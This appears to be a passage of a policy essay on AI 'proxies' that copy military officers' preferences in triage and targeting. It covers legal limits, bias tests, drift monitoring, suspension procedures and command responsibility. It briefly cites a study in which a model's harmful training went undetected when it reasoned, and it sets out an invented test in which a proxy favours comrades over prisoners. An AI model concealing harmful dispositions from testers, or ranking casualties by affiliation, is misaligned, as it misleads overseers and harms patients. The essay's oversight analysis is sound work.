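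An officer's preference for saving the most lives is easier to defend, because a patient's chance of survival and the resources needed to treat them are medical matters. *Ethical Dilemmas Faced by Military Health Personnel During High-Intensity Conflict* (2024) describes the aim of triage as saving as many lives as possible. Armies have long had an "expectant" category for casualties so badly hurt that treating them would lead to other deaths. Military lawyers generally accept this category, although a very literal reading of "urgent" might require treating the worst wounded first whatever their prospects.

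Suppose a surgeon has two hours, and three casualties will die without surgery. One needs both hours and would have an 80 per cent chance of survival. The other two need an hour each and would each have a 45 per cent chance. Operating on the pair saves 0.9 lives on average, against 0.8 for the single patient. But operating on the single patient is more likely to save at least one life, with a chance of 80 per cent against about 70 per cent for the pair. Competent surgeons could disagree about this without relying on a forbidden ground, so a proxy may copy whichever preference its surgeon has.

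### Soldiers who can return to duty

Some armies may want to treat first the soldiers who can fight again soonest, a practice often called "reverse triage".

The argument for letting a soldier's military usefulness affect who is treated first is that commanders already consider military aims when they decide how many surgeons, beds and drugs to provide, and choosing which soldiers to treat first continues that decision. Minor wounds are also quick to treat. Ten minutes of stitching might put a soldier back on the perimeter that protects the hospital, and if the perimeter falls, all the patients may die. The argument against is that usefulness to the army isn't a medical reason, because it doesn't make a soldier's wound more urgent.

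The strict reading fits Article 12 better, especially when the casualties are mixed. Wounded prisoners and civilians can never return to duty in the army that is treating them, so giving priority to casualties who can would always count against them and would in effect rank patients by affiliation. The permissive reading is more arguable when all the casualties belong to the same army, though the words "only urgent medical reasons" still apply. Engineers could also introduce this priority by accident, because Cohn and colleagues count the ability to return to duty as one sign of a good quality of life.

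An article on The Cove finds that military logic initially favours using scarce care to maximise combat effectiveness. It concludes that armies should give clinicians clear ethical guidance, endorsed by command, before a war starts. That conclusion is a good reason to keep return to duty out of personal profiles, whichever reading of the law is right. An army that thinks the law lets it favour soldiers who can return to duty should write that into doctrine, where lawyers can challenge it, rather than adopt it through one surgeon's answers to a questionnaire.

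Medics have some protection if the system copies an unlawful preference anyway. According to *Military-Medical Ethics and Just War*, Additional Protocol I was the first of these treaties to mention medical ethics, and its Article 16 forbids compelling medical staff to violate them. In a state that has joined the Protocol, a colonel's order to follow the system's recommendation therefore can't oblige a medic to treat the prisoners last.

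### A bold officer's attacks

The law leaves more room for an officer's temperament in decisions about attacks. Under Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States also accepts this proportionality rule as customary law. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić's campaign against Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

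This standard is objective. An excessive attack can't be defended on the grounds that the officer is bold by nature or that a proxy matched the officer closely. But the standard allows a range of decisions. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia accepted in 2000 that commanders with different doctrine and combat experience would not always agree in close cases.

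Whether engineers may copy an officer's boldness into a proxy depends on the kind of risk. An officer may generally accept more danger to their own troops or a greater chance that the mission fails, and engineers may copy that willingness, but not a readiness to fire on weak evidence. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

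Preferences about risk to civilians are harder to classify. Suppose two plans would each destroy the same bridge. Plan A will almost certainly kill two civilians. Plan B has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 20. Both average two deaths, but a cautious officer might prefer A and a bold one B. If the bridge is important enough that neither plan would be excessive, reasonable commanders could choose differently, and a proxy could follow its officer. But if a third plan could feasibly destroy the bridge at night, when nobody is near it, the officer's appetite for risk is irrelevant, because Article 57 requires feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

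Engineers may therefore encode a bold officer's profile, but only within limits set independently of that officer's boldness. The limits need a margin because some of the proxy's casualty estimates will be too low, so a proxy that goes right up to the edge of what is proportionate will sometimes cross it. A bold human will sometimes cross it too, but a human makes fewer of these decisions and may notice something the estimate left out. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that AI relies on preset metrics, whereas proportionality requires weighing the actual context. A boldness score from made-up scenarios is a preset metric, so it can't determine whether a plan is proportionate, though it can help to choose among plans that a person has already judged proportionate.

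### Weapons reviews and new profiles

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers, usually military lawyers with technical advisers, start with how the state intends to use the weapon. They check whether any treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They can approve it with conditions. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

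Article 36 doesn't apply to a triage proxy, which is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare, so a hospital would have to arrange its own legal check. It is less clear whether the article covers software that recommends targets. The software doesn't fire anything, but if staff routinely strike what it recommends, that routine is arguably a method of warfare.

Article 36 doesn't mention officer profiles either, so, like the American directive, it leaves open whether a new profile changes a weapon enough to need a new review. Loading a profile is only weakly comparable to posting a new commander to a missile battery, which doesn't require a weapons review. A commander has legal duties and can refuse an unlawful attack, while a profile is a setting inside the weapon and has no duties.

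A new profile should get a review if it could change what the system attacks or how much civilian harm it accepts, unless an earlier review already covered profiles like it. A profile that only changes how the system words its reports doesn't need one.

Reviewers who approve a range of profiles in advance should test combinations of attributes as well as each attribute separately. A system might behave acceptably when set to tolerate risk, or when set to decide on little information, yet be dangerous when set to do both. Four attributes, each set to its lowest or highest permitted value, give 2⁴ = 16 extreme combinations. Reviewers would also need to sample profiles between these extremes, because a language model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change smoothly.

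### Removing preferences and testing the result

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that anyone who makes a model steerable has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and that this choice can be subjective or arbitrary. The treaties already settle much of it for triage and targeting.

Engineers should remove what the law forbids before the officer's profile has any effect. For attacks, they should strike out unlawful plans. For triage, they should withhold nationality, unit and blame from the part of the system that ranks casualties, because these are unlawful reasons for ranking one casualty above another. They can then use the profile to choose among whatever remains. They shouldn't add lawfulness to the profile as one more attribute averaged with the rest, because an unlawful option that closely matched the officer on everything else could still be chosen.

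Withholding which side a casualty fought on doesn't guarantee neutrality, because the proxy may infer it from their language, equipment or type of wound. The last step is therefore to test the proxy with pairs of cases that are identical except for one forbidden ground.

Suppose testers write 200 cases in which a casualty competes with another patient for the next place in surgery. Each case has two versions with the same injuries, vital signs and competing patient, but the casualty is a soldier from the colonel's own unit in one and an enemy prisoner in the other. The invented results below show how often the proxy put the casualty first.

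| | First as a prisoner | Second as a prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| **First as a comrade** | 90 | 22 |
| **Second as a comrade** | 4 | 84 |

As a comrade, the casualty comes first in 112 cases (56 per cent), and as a prisoner, in 94 (47 per cent). If testers ignored the pairing and compared those two percentages, they might attribute the gap to luck, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

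Affiliation made no difference in 174 of the 200 pairs. In the other 26 the order changed, 22 times in favour of the comrade and four times in favour of the prisoner. If affiliation had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 1,900 tests. The proxy almost certainly favours comrades, by a net 18 places in 200 close cases.

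Testers should then run the same pairs with the colonel's profile switched off. If the bias disappears, the profile caused it. Otherwise, the cause is the underlying model or the way the system describes casualties.

Even if none of the 200 pairs changed in such a test, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 pairs with no changes. Article 12 also sets no permitted percentage of discrimination, so a hospital can't excuse a known bias by saying it is small.

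Pairs of patients who differ in disability need to be chosen more carefully, because some disabilities affect a patient's chance of surviving surgery. A clinician would have to confirm that the difference is medically irrelevant, as with an old amputation in someone with a new chest wound.

### How much personal judgement is left

The proxy still preserves several real differences between competent people, though it may seem to keep little of the officer. It leaves out preferences about merit and affiliation completely and those about quality of life mostly, and lawyers limit the officer's boldness. The army loses nothing it could lawfully have used, because the officer was never entitled to act on the unlawful preferences in person.

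| Preference a proxy may copy | Legal limit |
|---|---|
| More lives on average, or a better chance of saving someone | Only medical reasons may count |
| Missing an emergency, or wasting a place in surgery | The same weights for friend, enemy and civilian |
| The medic's own safety | No abandoning casualties whom the medic could practicably help |
| Searching for more casualties, or staying with the present ones | No neglect of either duty |
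| Danger to the officer's own troops | No excessive harm to civilians |

The duty to search, listed in the fourth row, comes from the Geneva Conventions. According to a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties to a conflict must take all possible measures to find and collect the wounded without delay.

The weighting in the second row can change who gets surgery. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If the ratio is r, it makes sense to refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + r). The threshold is about 17 per cent for a surgeon with a ratio of 5 and about 9 per cent for one with a ratio of 10. The second surgeon would give the next place in surgery to a casualty with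 a 12 per cent chance of hidden internal bleeding and the first would not, though both would be acting for medical reasons.

Yamin and colleagues tested language models on civilian emergency cases and found that capable models generally moved towards whatever ratio the prompt specified, although the Claude models moved less than instructed at the extremes. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' choices still implied one, which varied by model and with the amount of reasoning. If engineers left this preference out of a proxy, it would therefore apply a ratio that no officer had chosen.

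The objection weakens the evidence that people trust proxies. The military medics who preferred the aligned system in 85 per cent of choices were judging systems tuned on several attributes at once, and the four attributes listed by McVay and colleagues included merit and affiliation. The medics may have preferred the aligned system partly because it favoured the people they would have favoured themselves, on grounds that the law forbids. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment using only the lawful attributes.

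## Detecting and correcting drift between proxy and person

Even a profile that contains only lawful preferences describes the officer as they were when engineers measured them. Drift is the growing difference between what the proxy decides and what the officer would now decide. A divergence score can show that their choices differ more than before, but not which of them changed. The officer may have changed after a hard deployment or a new post. A software company may have updated the underlying model, or the staff may have edited the profile. Casualties may be arriving in circumstances that the probes never covered. Or perhaps nothing has changed, because people and language models both answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

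These explanations call for different remedies, so testers need comparisons that vary one thing at a time.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The same officer, and the same proxy, answering twice within a few days |
| The officer has changed | The officer's answers now and at the start, on the same probes |
| The model has changed | The same profile in the old model and the new one |
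| Staff have edited the profile | The old and edited profiles in the same model |
| The situation is outside the probes | Officer and proxy on recent cases, then on the original probes |

Most of these comparisons are possible only if someone has kept the officer's original answers, the original profile and a working copy of the original model.

### How steady a person's answers are

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs with the layout shuffled. In the larger study, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They chose their usual patient at least 99 per cent of the time on easy pairs, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people were perfectly consistent.

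A person's answers will differ between two rounds of testing more often than that, because the person can waver in either round. The averages and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that answers to the controversial pairs would differ between rounds 17 to 20 per cent of the time, even if nobody's priorities had changed. It would therefore not be unusual for a colonel to reverse one hard answer in six.

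People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. They wavered most when, by their own priorities, the two patients were nearly equal. This complicates measuring an officer's priorities, because close calls reveal the most about them but are also the least repeatable.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent. Models fitted to simulated answers that followed a fixed rule agreed on only about 88 per cent, because each was fitted to just 60 answers. Models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different people. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since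 the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions and so had more data.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated scenarios 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but pure noise would not increase with time, so some people's priorities were probably shifting within two weeks. For the least stable participants, AI models trained on one session usually made more errors the later the answers they had to predict.

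Cohn and colleagues assume that attributes are stable. The kidney studies make it risky to rely on that assumption for a two-year posting without checking. They don't refute it, because a medic with fixed priorities would still waver on near-ties. The participants were also laypeople, and no real patients were at stake. Trained medics may be steadier, or years of treating real casualties may change them more than two weeks of questionnaires would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) finds no real-world benchmarks for personalisation over long periods.

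Fatigue is particularly hard to distinguish from learning. Many of Keswani's participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices would look the same either way. Testers should therefore record how long an officer has been awake and ask for reasons as well as choices.

### How much of the officer was in the copy

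A gap between proxy and officer that existed from the start isn't drift. The best evidence on such gaps comes from civilian "digital twins", language models that receive data about a real person and predict that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both twins and humans new questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes.

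The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 means that every answer matched and an answer one step away on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. This was only slightly more than the same model scored with no personal information (0.734) or when given only facts such as age, sex and income (0.746). Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others.

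Earlier studies reported scores of 85 and 88 per cent for digital twins, but they calculated these by dividing the twins' accuracy by how accurately people reproduced their own answers. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins behind the 88 per cent figure were right about 72 per cent of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports 68 to 72 per cent accuracy across 17 tasks, with correlations on individual questions mostly below 0.30.

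An officer proxy's task is easier in one respect, because its probes resemble the decisions it will make. Zhang and Ma found that a small set of closely relevant answers predicted personality almost as well as everything known about the person. But Peng's result suggests that much of a proxy's apparent resemblance to the colonel may come from the language model. If so, replacing the model could change the proxy's decisions more than a year of experience changes the colonel's.

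### When the software changes

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to match three models to one physician's decisions about which of two patients to see first. Kohane measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. After 100 examples of the physician's decisions, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced's fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. Results varied a lot between runs, and all three models are now obsolete, but a hospital still can't assume that examples which improve a proxy in one model will improve it in the next.

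Sometimes the hospital will have to replace the model. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, wanted to reuse a triage method published the year before. It depended on external servers and ran on Llama 2, which was already dated, so they rebuilt it on GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model that a colonel approved could easily need replacing before the colonel's posting ends.

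Other changes come without notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that companies update models under unchanged names. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A persona built in ChatGPT, like D6.1, is exposed to such changes.

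Kaplan also trained two small models on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice to see whether tests would detect the harmful training. The model that reasoned before answering gave normal-looking answers even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A field hospital might switch reasoning off to save time, so testers need to check both settings. They should also report each trait separately, because the changes were concentrated in particular traits and an overall score would have hidden them.

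A persona can fade within a single conversation even if nobody updates anything. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different degrees of ADHD, a condition with established rating scales. Over the later part of an 18-turn conversation, the models' self-ratings on a questionnaire barely changed, but other models' ratings of the strongest persona's symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. A proxy could likewise keep passing its probes while handling the fortieth casualty of the night differently from the first.

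Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested remedies in 28-turn conversations. Without a remedy, the personas' average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the whole persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and instructions about the particular behaviours that had changed slowed it by 87 per cent, but nothing stopped it completely. The targeted instructions aimed to restore the persona's own early behaviour, so the same technique would return a proxy to its starting point, even if that matched the officer badly. Starting a fresh session for each casualty would be simpler and probably safer. A planning persona needs to remember earlier work, so its users should run some probes late in a long session.

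### Situations outside the probes

Suppose every probe assumed that a helicopter would arrive within the hour, and now the weather has grounded all flights until tomorrow. The proxy will still produce a ranking, but nobody asked the surgeon about cases like these. This may not strictly be drift, since neither the surgeon nor the software has changed. The proxy should refer such cases to a human, and engineers should later put them to the surgeon as new probes. For software to flag these cases, engineers have to list the conditions that the original probes covered, such as evacuation times and available blood.

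The way a familiar dilemma is described can change a model's verdict on it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of personal dilemmas from four models. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, verdicts survived superficial changes but flipped when the narrator's point of view changed. Probes are usually written in the second person ("you are the medic"), whereas live casualty reports are in the third person, so a proxy should also be tested on reports in the form it will receive.

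The layout of a question can also affect the answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten leading models and found that some favoured a particular word or a particular position in the list of options. In the most extreme case, this accounted for nearly all of an apparent bias of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If engineers edit the probe form between two rounds, the effect of the edit can therefore look like a change in the proxy. They should keep the wording fixed and balance the order of the options.

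### When the staff edit the colonel

Eads proposes a shared version of D6.1 that every staff section would refine. It would also take in the brigade's standard procedures, briefing formats and past decision matrices, so that its outputs automatically fit unit standards. This could make it a better planning tool, but it would gradually stop being a copy of Colonel Neal.

If each edit moves the profile 5 per cent of the way towards the editor's own preferences, the colonel's preferences make up 49 per cent of the profile after 14 edits (0.95¹⁴). Each edit looks minor, and the editors may all believe they are making the proxy more like the colonel.

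An edit to the proxy is legitimate if it records something Colonel Neal said or decided and he confirms it. An edit that records what the logistics section wants belongs in a separate layer of unit rules. A staff that prefers a version blending the two can keep it under the regiment's name instead of Neal's, so that a captain who consults it knows it expresses the staff's collective opinion.

### How many probes it takes to see a change

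Suppose that in 70 per cent of probes an officer picks the option that saves the most lives. With 12 probes, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.7 × 0.3/12), or about 13 percentage points. The officer could easily score 58 per cent in March and 83 per cent in June without any change in judgment.

Now suppose the true rate falls from 70 to 60 per cent. Testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of probes needed in each round is approximately:

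n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 350 probes in each round. At a minute per probe, that is nearly six hours of the officer's time for one attribute and about 23 hours for four.

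With 12 probes in each round, the chance of detecting the same fall is about 8 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. Twelve probes would reliably detect only a fall as large as one from 70 to about 20 per cent.

Testers can save time by giving the officer the same probes in both rounds, so that differences in difficulty between cases don't affect the comparison. If one answer in five changes between rounds, about 155 probes are enough to detect the ten-point fall. The officer may remember earlier answers, so testers should shuffle the layout, as Boerstler and colleagues did.

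The proxy can answer thousands of probes overnight, but repeating the same probes has limited value. Kaplan treats six paraphrases of one question as a single unit because the answers tend to be correlated. Running 12 probes 30 times each gives a precise estimate of what the proxy does in 12 situations but very little information about any others.

A result of "no significant change" can also be falsely reassuring. If an officer scores 70 per cent on 30 probes in each of two rounds, the true rate could still have moved by about 23 points in either direction. With 350 different probes in each round, it could have moved by about seven points. Kaplan therefore recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

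Frequent testing, by contrast, raises the risk of false alarms. A hospital that tests four attributes every quarter runs 16 tests a year. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 56 per cent. An alarm should therefore normally lead to a second test on fresh probes before anyone concludes that the officer has changed.

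### Running a proxy and suspending it

These findings suggest an operating procedure, though nobody appears to have tested one on an officer proxy. The hospital would first freeze the proxy's model, profile, instructions, settings and any stored cases. Nobody could change these without approval and a new test. Freezing is easiest on hardware the hospital controls. If a commercial service can't guarantee a fixed version, the hospital should assume the proxy may change on any day.

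Before first use, the officer and the proxy would each answer the probes twice to show how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. Engineers would then alter a test copy of the profile by a known amount and check that the probes detect the change. Kaplan uses both steps and compares them to checking a laboratory scale against itself and against known weights.

The proxy could take its full test every week and after every update. The officer can't be tested that often, but could answer 30 different probes a month, or 360 a year. At that rate, the officer may be halfway through the posting before a ten-point change shows up. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of live cases each week, with the officer deciding each one before seeing what the proxy chose. A new post, a long deployment or a mass-casualty event should prompt a full round of testing once the officer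 has rested.

Leins and colleagues found that corrections triggered by measured drift worked no better overall than corrections on a fixed schedule. Their trigger went off so often that it did not reduce the number of interventions. A hospital should therefore keep to its testing calendar even when no alarm has sounded.

The commander should set the thresholds for restricting or suspending the proxy before seeing any results. For instance, if any attribute appears to change by ten points, the commander could restrict the proxy to recommendations while testers repeat the measurement, then suspend it if they confirm the change. The commander should suspend the proxy immediately after an unexplained software update, a single decision made on a ground the law forbids, or a single treatable casualty left untreated without a reason the officer would accept. In the last two cases, waiting for statistical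 significance would mean waiting for more victims.

The clinician on duty should be able to suspend the proxy without anyone else's approval, but only the deploying commander should be able to restore it. Suspension is realistic only if the staff can still do triage without the proxy, so they have to practise working without it.

An edit log would record who changed what and when, the evidence for the change, whether the officer approved it, and the test results before and after. It would also show who knew about drift and when, which can matter for a commander's criminal liability.

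The profile should expire automatically on the day the officer hands over command, because the officer's permission should end then. A note at the end of Eads's article describes the 2nd Cavalry Regiment as D6.1's "first assignment", which suggests that it might later move to another unit. A new unit would have different staff, tasks and casualties, so the old test results would not show whether the proxy was fit for them. A successor who obtains a new permission should therefore start with a new baseline.

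### When the officer disagrees with the profile

Suppose a surgeon's profile gives high priority to saving the most lives. At three in the morning, after losing a young soldier, the surgeon overrides the proxy and spends two hours on one badly wounded patient. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, their later one or something else, and conclude that it depends on why the preference changed.

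The older profile has the advantage that the surgeon formed it while rested, inspected it and approved it. One reason to have a proxy is that it doesn't get tired or grieve. But the surgeon may have learned something since approving the profile, and can see the patient.

For the patient on the table, the surgeon's present decision should override the proxy's, provided it is lawful and the surgeon has authority over the case. The proxy has no authority of its own. But the override shouldn't immediately change the profile, because one night's decision would then govern every later casualty. Someone should ask the surgeon about the decision a few days later. If the surgeon still holds the new view and can explain it, engineers should retune the proxy, and otherwise they should keep the old profile.

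That conversation may change the surgeon's mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some people reversed their view of whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. The best guide may therefore be what the surgeon thinks after explaining both the old profile and the first reaction.

A surgeon who has left the hospital has no authority over its patients, but their current view is still important evidence, because the hospital can't honestly keep presenting a priority as the surgeon's judgment once it knows the surgeon has abandoned it. The current commander would have to adopt the priority as their own or drop it.

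Once a change is confirmed, engineers should measure the officer's judgment again. Telling the proxy that a year has passed probably won't be enough. Zhang and Ma changed the dates and events in the instructions for digital twins of people surveyed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and most models' accuracy moved by half a percentage point or less. Adding new guidance to old guidance may not work either, since *HorizonBench* (2026) links the errors it found to earlier evidence that models favour older information over newer.

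*WASP* (2026) compares how well different samples of a person's past writing help a model predict their next text. The most recent sample helped most. The oldest had about half of the most recent sample's advantage over a stranger's writing in one dataset and only 7 per cent of it in the other.

### When the officer starts to imitate the proxy

One weakness of recent material is that the proxy may have helped write it. If D6.1 drafts planning guidance, Colonel Neal approves it with light changes, and the staff feed the approved text back into D6.1, the persona is partly learning from itself. Neal may also get used to the persona's phrasing and priorities and start to use them unprompted.

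A proxy could plausibly change the judgment of the officer it copies, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this in officers. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chan and others on how AI "assessments" influence moral decisions, in which people's kidney decisions varied with the feedback they received and its source. A proxy would give an officer such feedback every day, with the added authority of supposedly being the officer's own opinion.

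Ordinary drift tests would miss an officer's shift toward a faulty proxy, or even count it as an improvement. Suppose an officer's true level on some attribute is 0.8 and engineers wrongly set the proxy to 0.6. If the officer closes a quarter of the remaining gap every three months, after a year the officer is at 0.66 and the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.06. The alignment score rises, and the engineers may take this as evidence that the proxy was right, though it was wrong from the start.

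To detect whether the officer's judgment has shifted toward the proxy's, testers have to compare the officer's current answers with the officer's original answers as well as the proxy's. They should collect the new answers before the officer sees the proxy's, and mark every document the proxy helped to draft so that nobody uses it for retuning. The officer could also do some planning or triage exercises each month with the proxy switched off.

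It isn't necessarily bad if the officer's judgment has moved towards the proxy's. A surgeon with a similar proxy, for example, might see it apply their stated priorities consistently and realise that they had been making exceptions for no good reason. Testers can ask the surgeon to defend the new view without referring to the proxy's recommendations. If the surgeon's only defence is that the proxy usually decides that way, the hospital no longer has an independent human judgment to check the proxy against.

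## When a commander is criminally responsible for what the proxy does

A hospital's logs may show that a commander knew a proxy was sending wounded prisoners to surgery last and left it running. Whether that is a crime depends largely on a doctrine that courts developed for generals whose soldiers murdered and looted. According to the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, commanders can be directly responsible for their own crimes, or responsible for failing to take proper measures against the crimes of subordinates. Here, "command responsibility" means only the second kind. It matters most when the commander did not want anyone to die and did not choose the casualty who died.

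At the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove that the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed, or were about to commit, a crime the court can try. They must prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control those subordinates properly.

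### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. In that time his troops committed atrocities against civilians and prisoners on an enormous scale, and an American military commission sentenced him to death. According to Justia's summary of his Supreme Court case, the core of the charge was that he failed in his duty to control his troops. His lawyers objected that nobody had accused him of committing or ordering the crimes. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* reproduces the Supreme Court's 1946 answer that the charge was about his own breach of duty. The Court let the conviction stand without reviewing the evidence for it.

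In a dissent reproduced by the Future of Freedom Foundation, Justice Frank Murphy objected that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes. A rule that required no knowledge would make a commander criminally responsible for a proxy's crimes even if there had been no sign of them. Later judges have read the case more narrowly. The ICTY (2001), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, pointed out that the commission had relied on how widespread the crimes were. Their scale and duration should have put Yamashita on notice.

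The treaty rule is Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977. A superior can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if the superior knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The superior must also have failed to take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders who are aware of breaches to begin disciplinary or criminal action where appropriate.

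In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the ICTY held that a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes only if he has effective control over them, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp without a formal appointment and argued that he therefore had no authority over it. The judges upheld the finding against him because he controlled the guards, arranged transfers and could release prisoners, and because discipline was better when he was there. A court can presume effective control from a title, but evidence can rebut the presumption.

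Article 28 of the ICC's founding treaty (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*) keeps the requirement of effective control. The article's most important test has been the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help the president fight a rebellion. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 of murder, rape and pillaging by his troops. In the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly assessed which measures he could have taken.

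### What a commander has to know

The ICTY's standard, "had reason to know", and the ICC's, "should have known", can lead to different verdicts on a commander who never checks what subordinates are doing. The ICTY held that, under customary law, commanders were not criminally responsible merely for failing to find out what their subordinates were doing. A commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may therefore face discipline without being criminally liable. But a commander who has general information pointing to possible crimes must inquire further, and a court may presume knowledge if a commander had the means to find out and deliberately avoided doing so.

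Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, read the ICC's standard as one of negligence. They rely on an early decision in the Bemba case, which held that commanders must actively seek information about their troops even if no report has reached them. The appeals judges later asked the parties whether the ICC's standard differed from the ICTY's, then acquitted Bemba without deciding. Although the text of Article 28 is settled law, it remains unsettled how much more it demands than the ICTY's standard.

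| Law | Who it covers | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and the ICTY | Superiors | Knew, or had information that called for further inquiry |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders | Knew or should have known |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated crimes |
| US Military Commissions Act of 2009 | Mainly foreign enemy fighters | Knew, had reason to know or should have known |

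The stricter test in Article 28(b), whose text appears in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, could apply to a civilian director of a military hospital. If the proxy counted as a subordinate, a colonel who never asked for a drift report might be guilty at the ICC, while a civilian director who did the same might not. Under the ICTY's rule, the colonel would have a good defence unless other information had already given cause for concern. That rule gives a cynical commander a reason not to test the proxy. The risk that a court would find the commander had deliberately avoided the results reduces that incentive but does not remove it.

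### American courts-martial

The United States has joined neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute. The ICTY quoted the Army's 1956 field manual, which made a commander responsible for war crimes he should have known about "through reports received by him or through other means". The Army replaced that manual in 2019, and in any case a manual does not create an offence. The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no general article on command responsibility.

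Article 77 of the Code covers people who help others commit crimes. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, someone who has a duty to stop a crime but doesn't act can become a party to it, but only if the inaction is intended to aid or encourage the perpetrator and does so. Commanders can be hard to convict under American law. In 1971, the military judge in the trial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, told the panel that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known of the killings, and the panel acquitted him.

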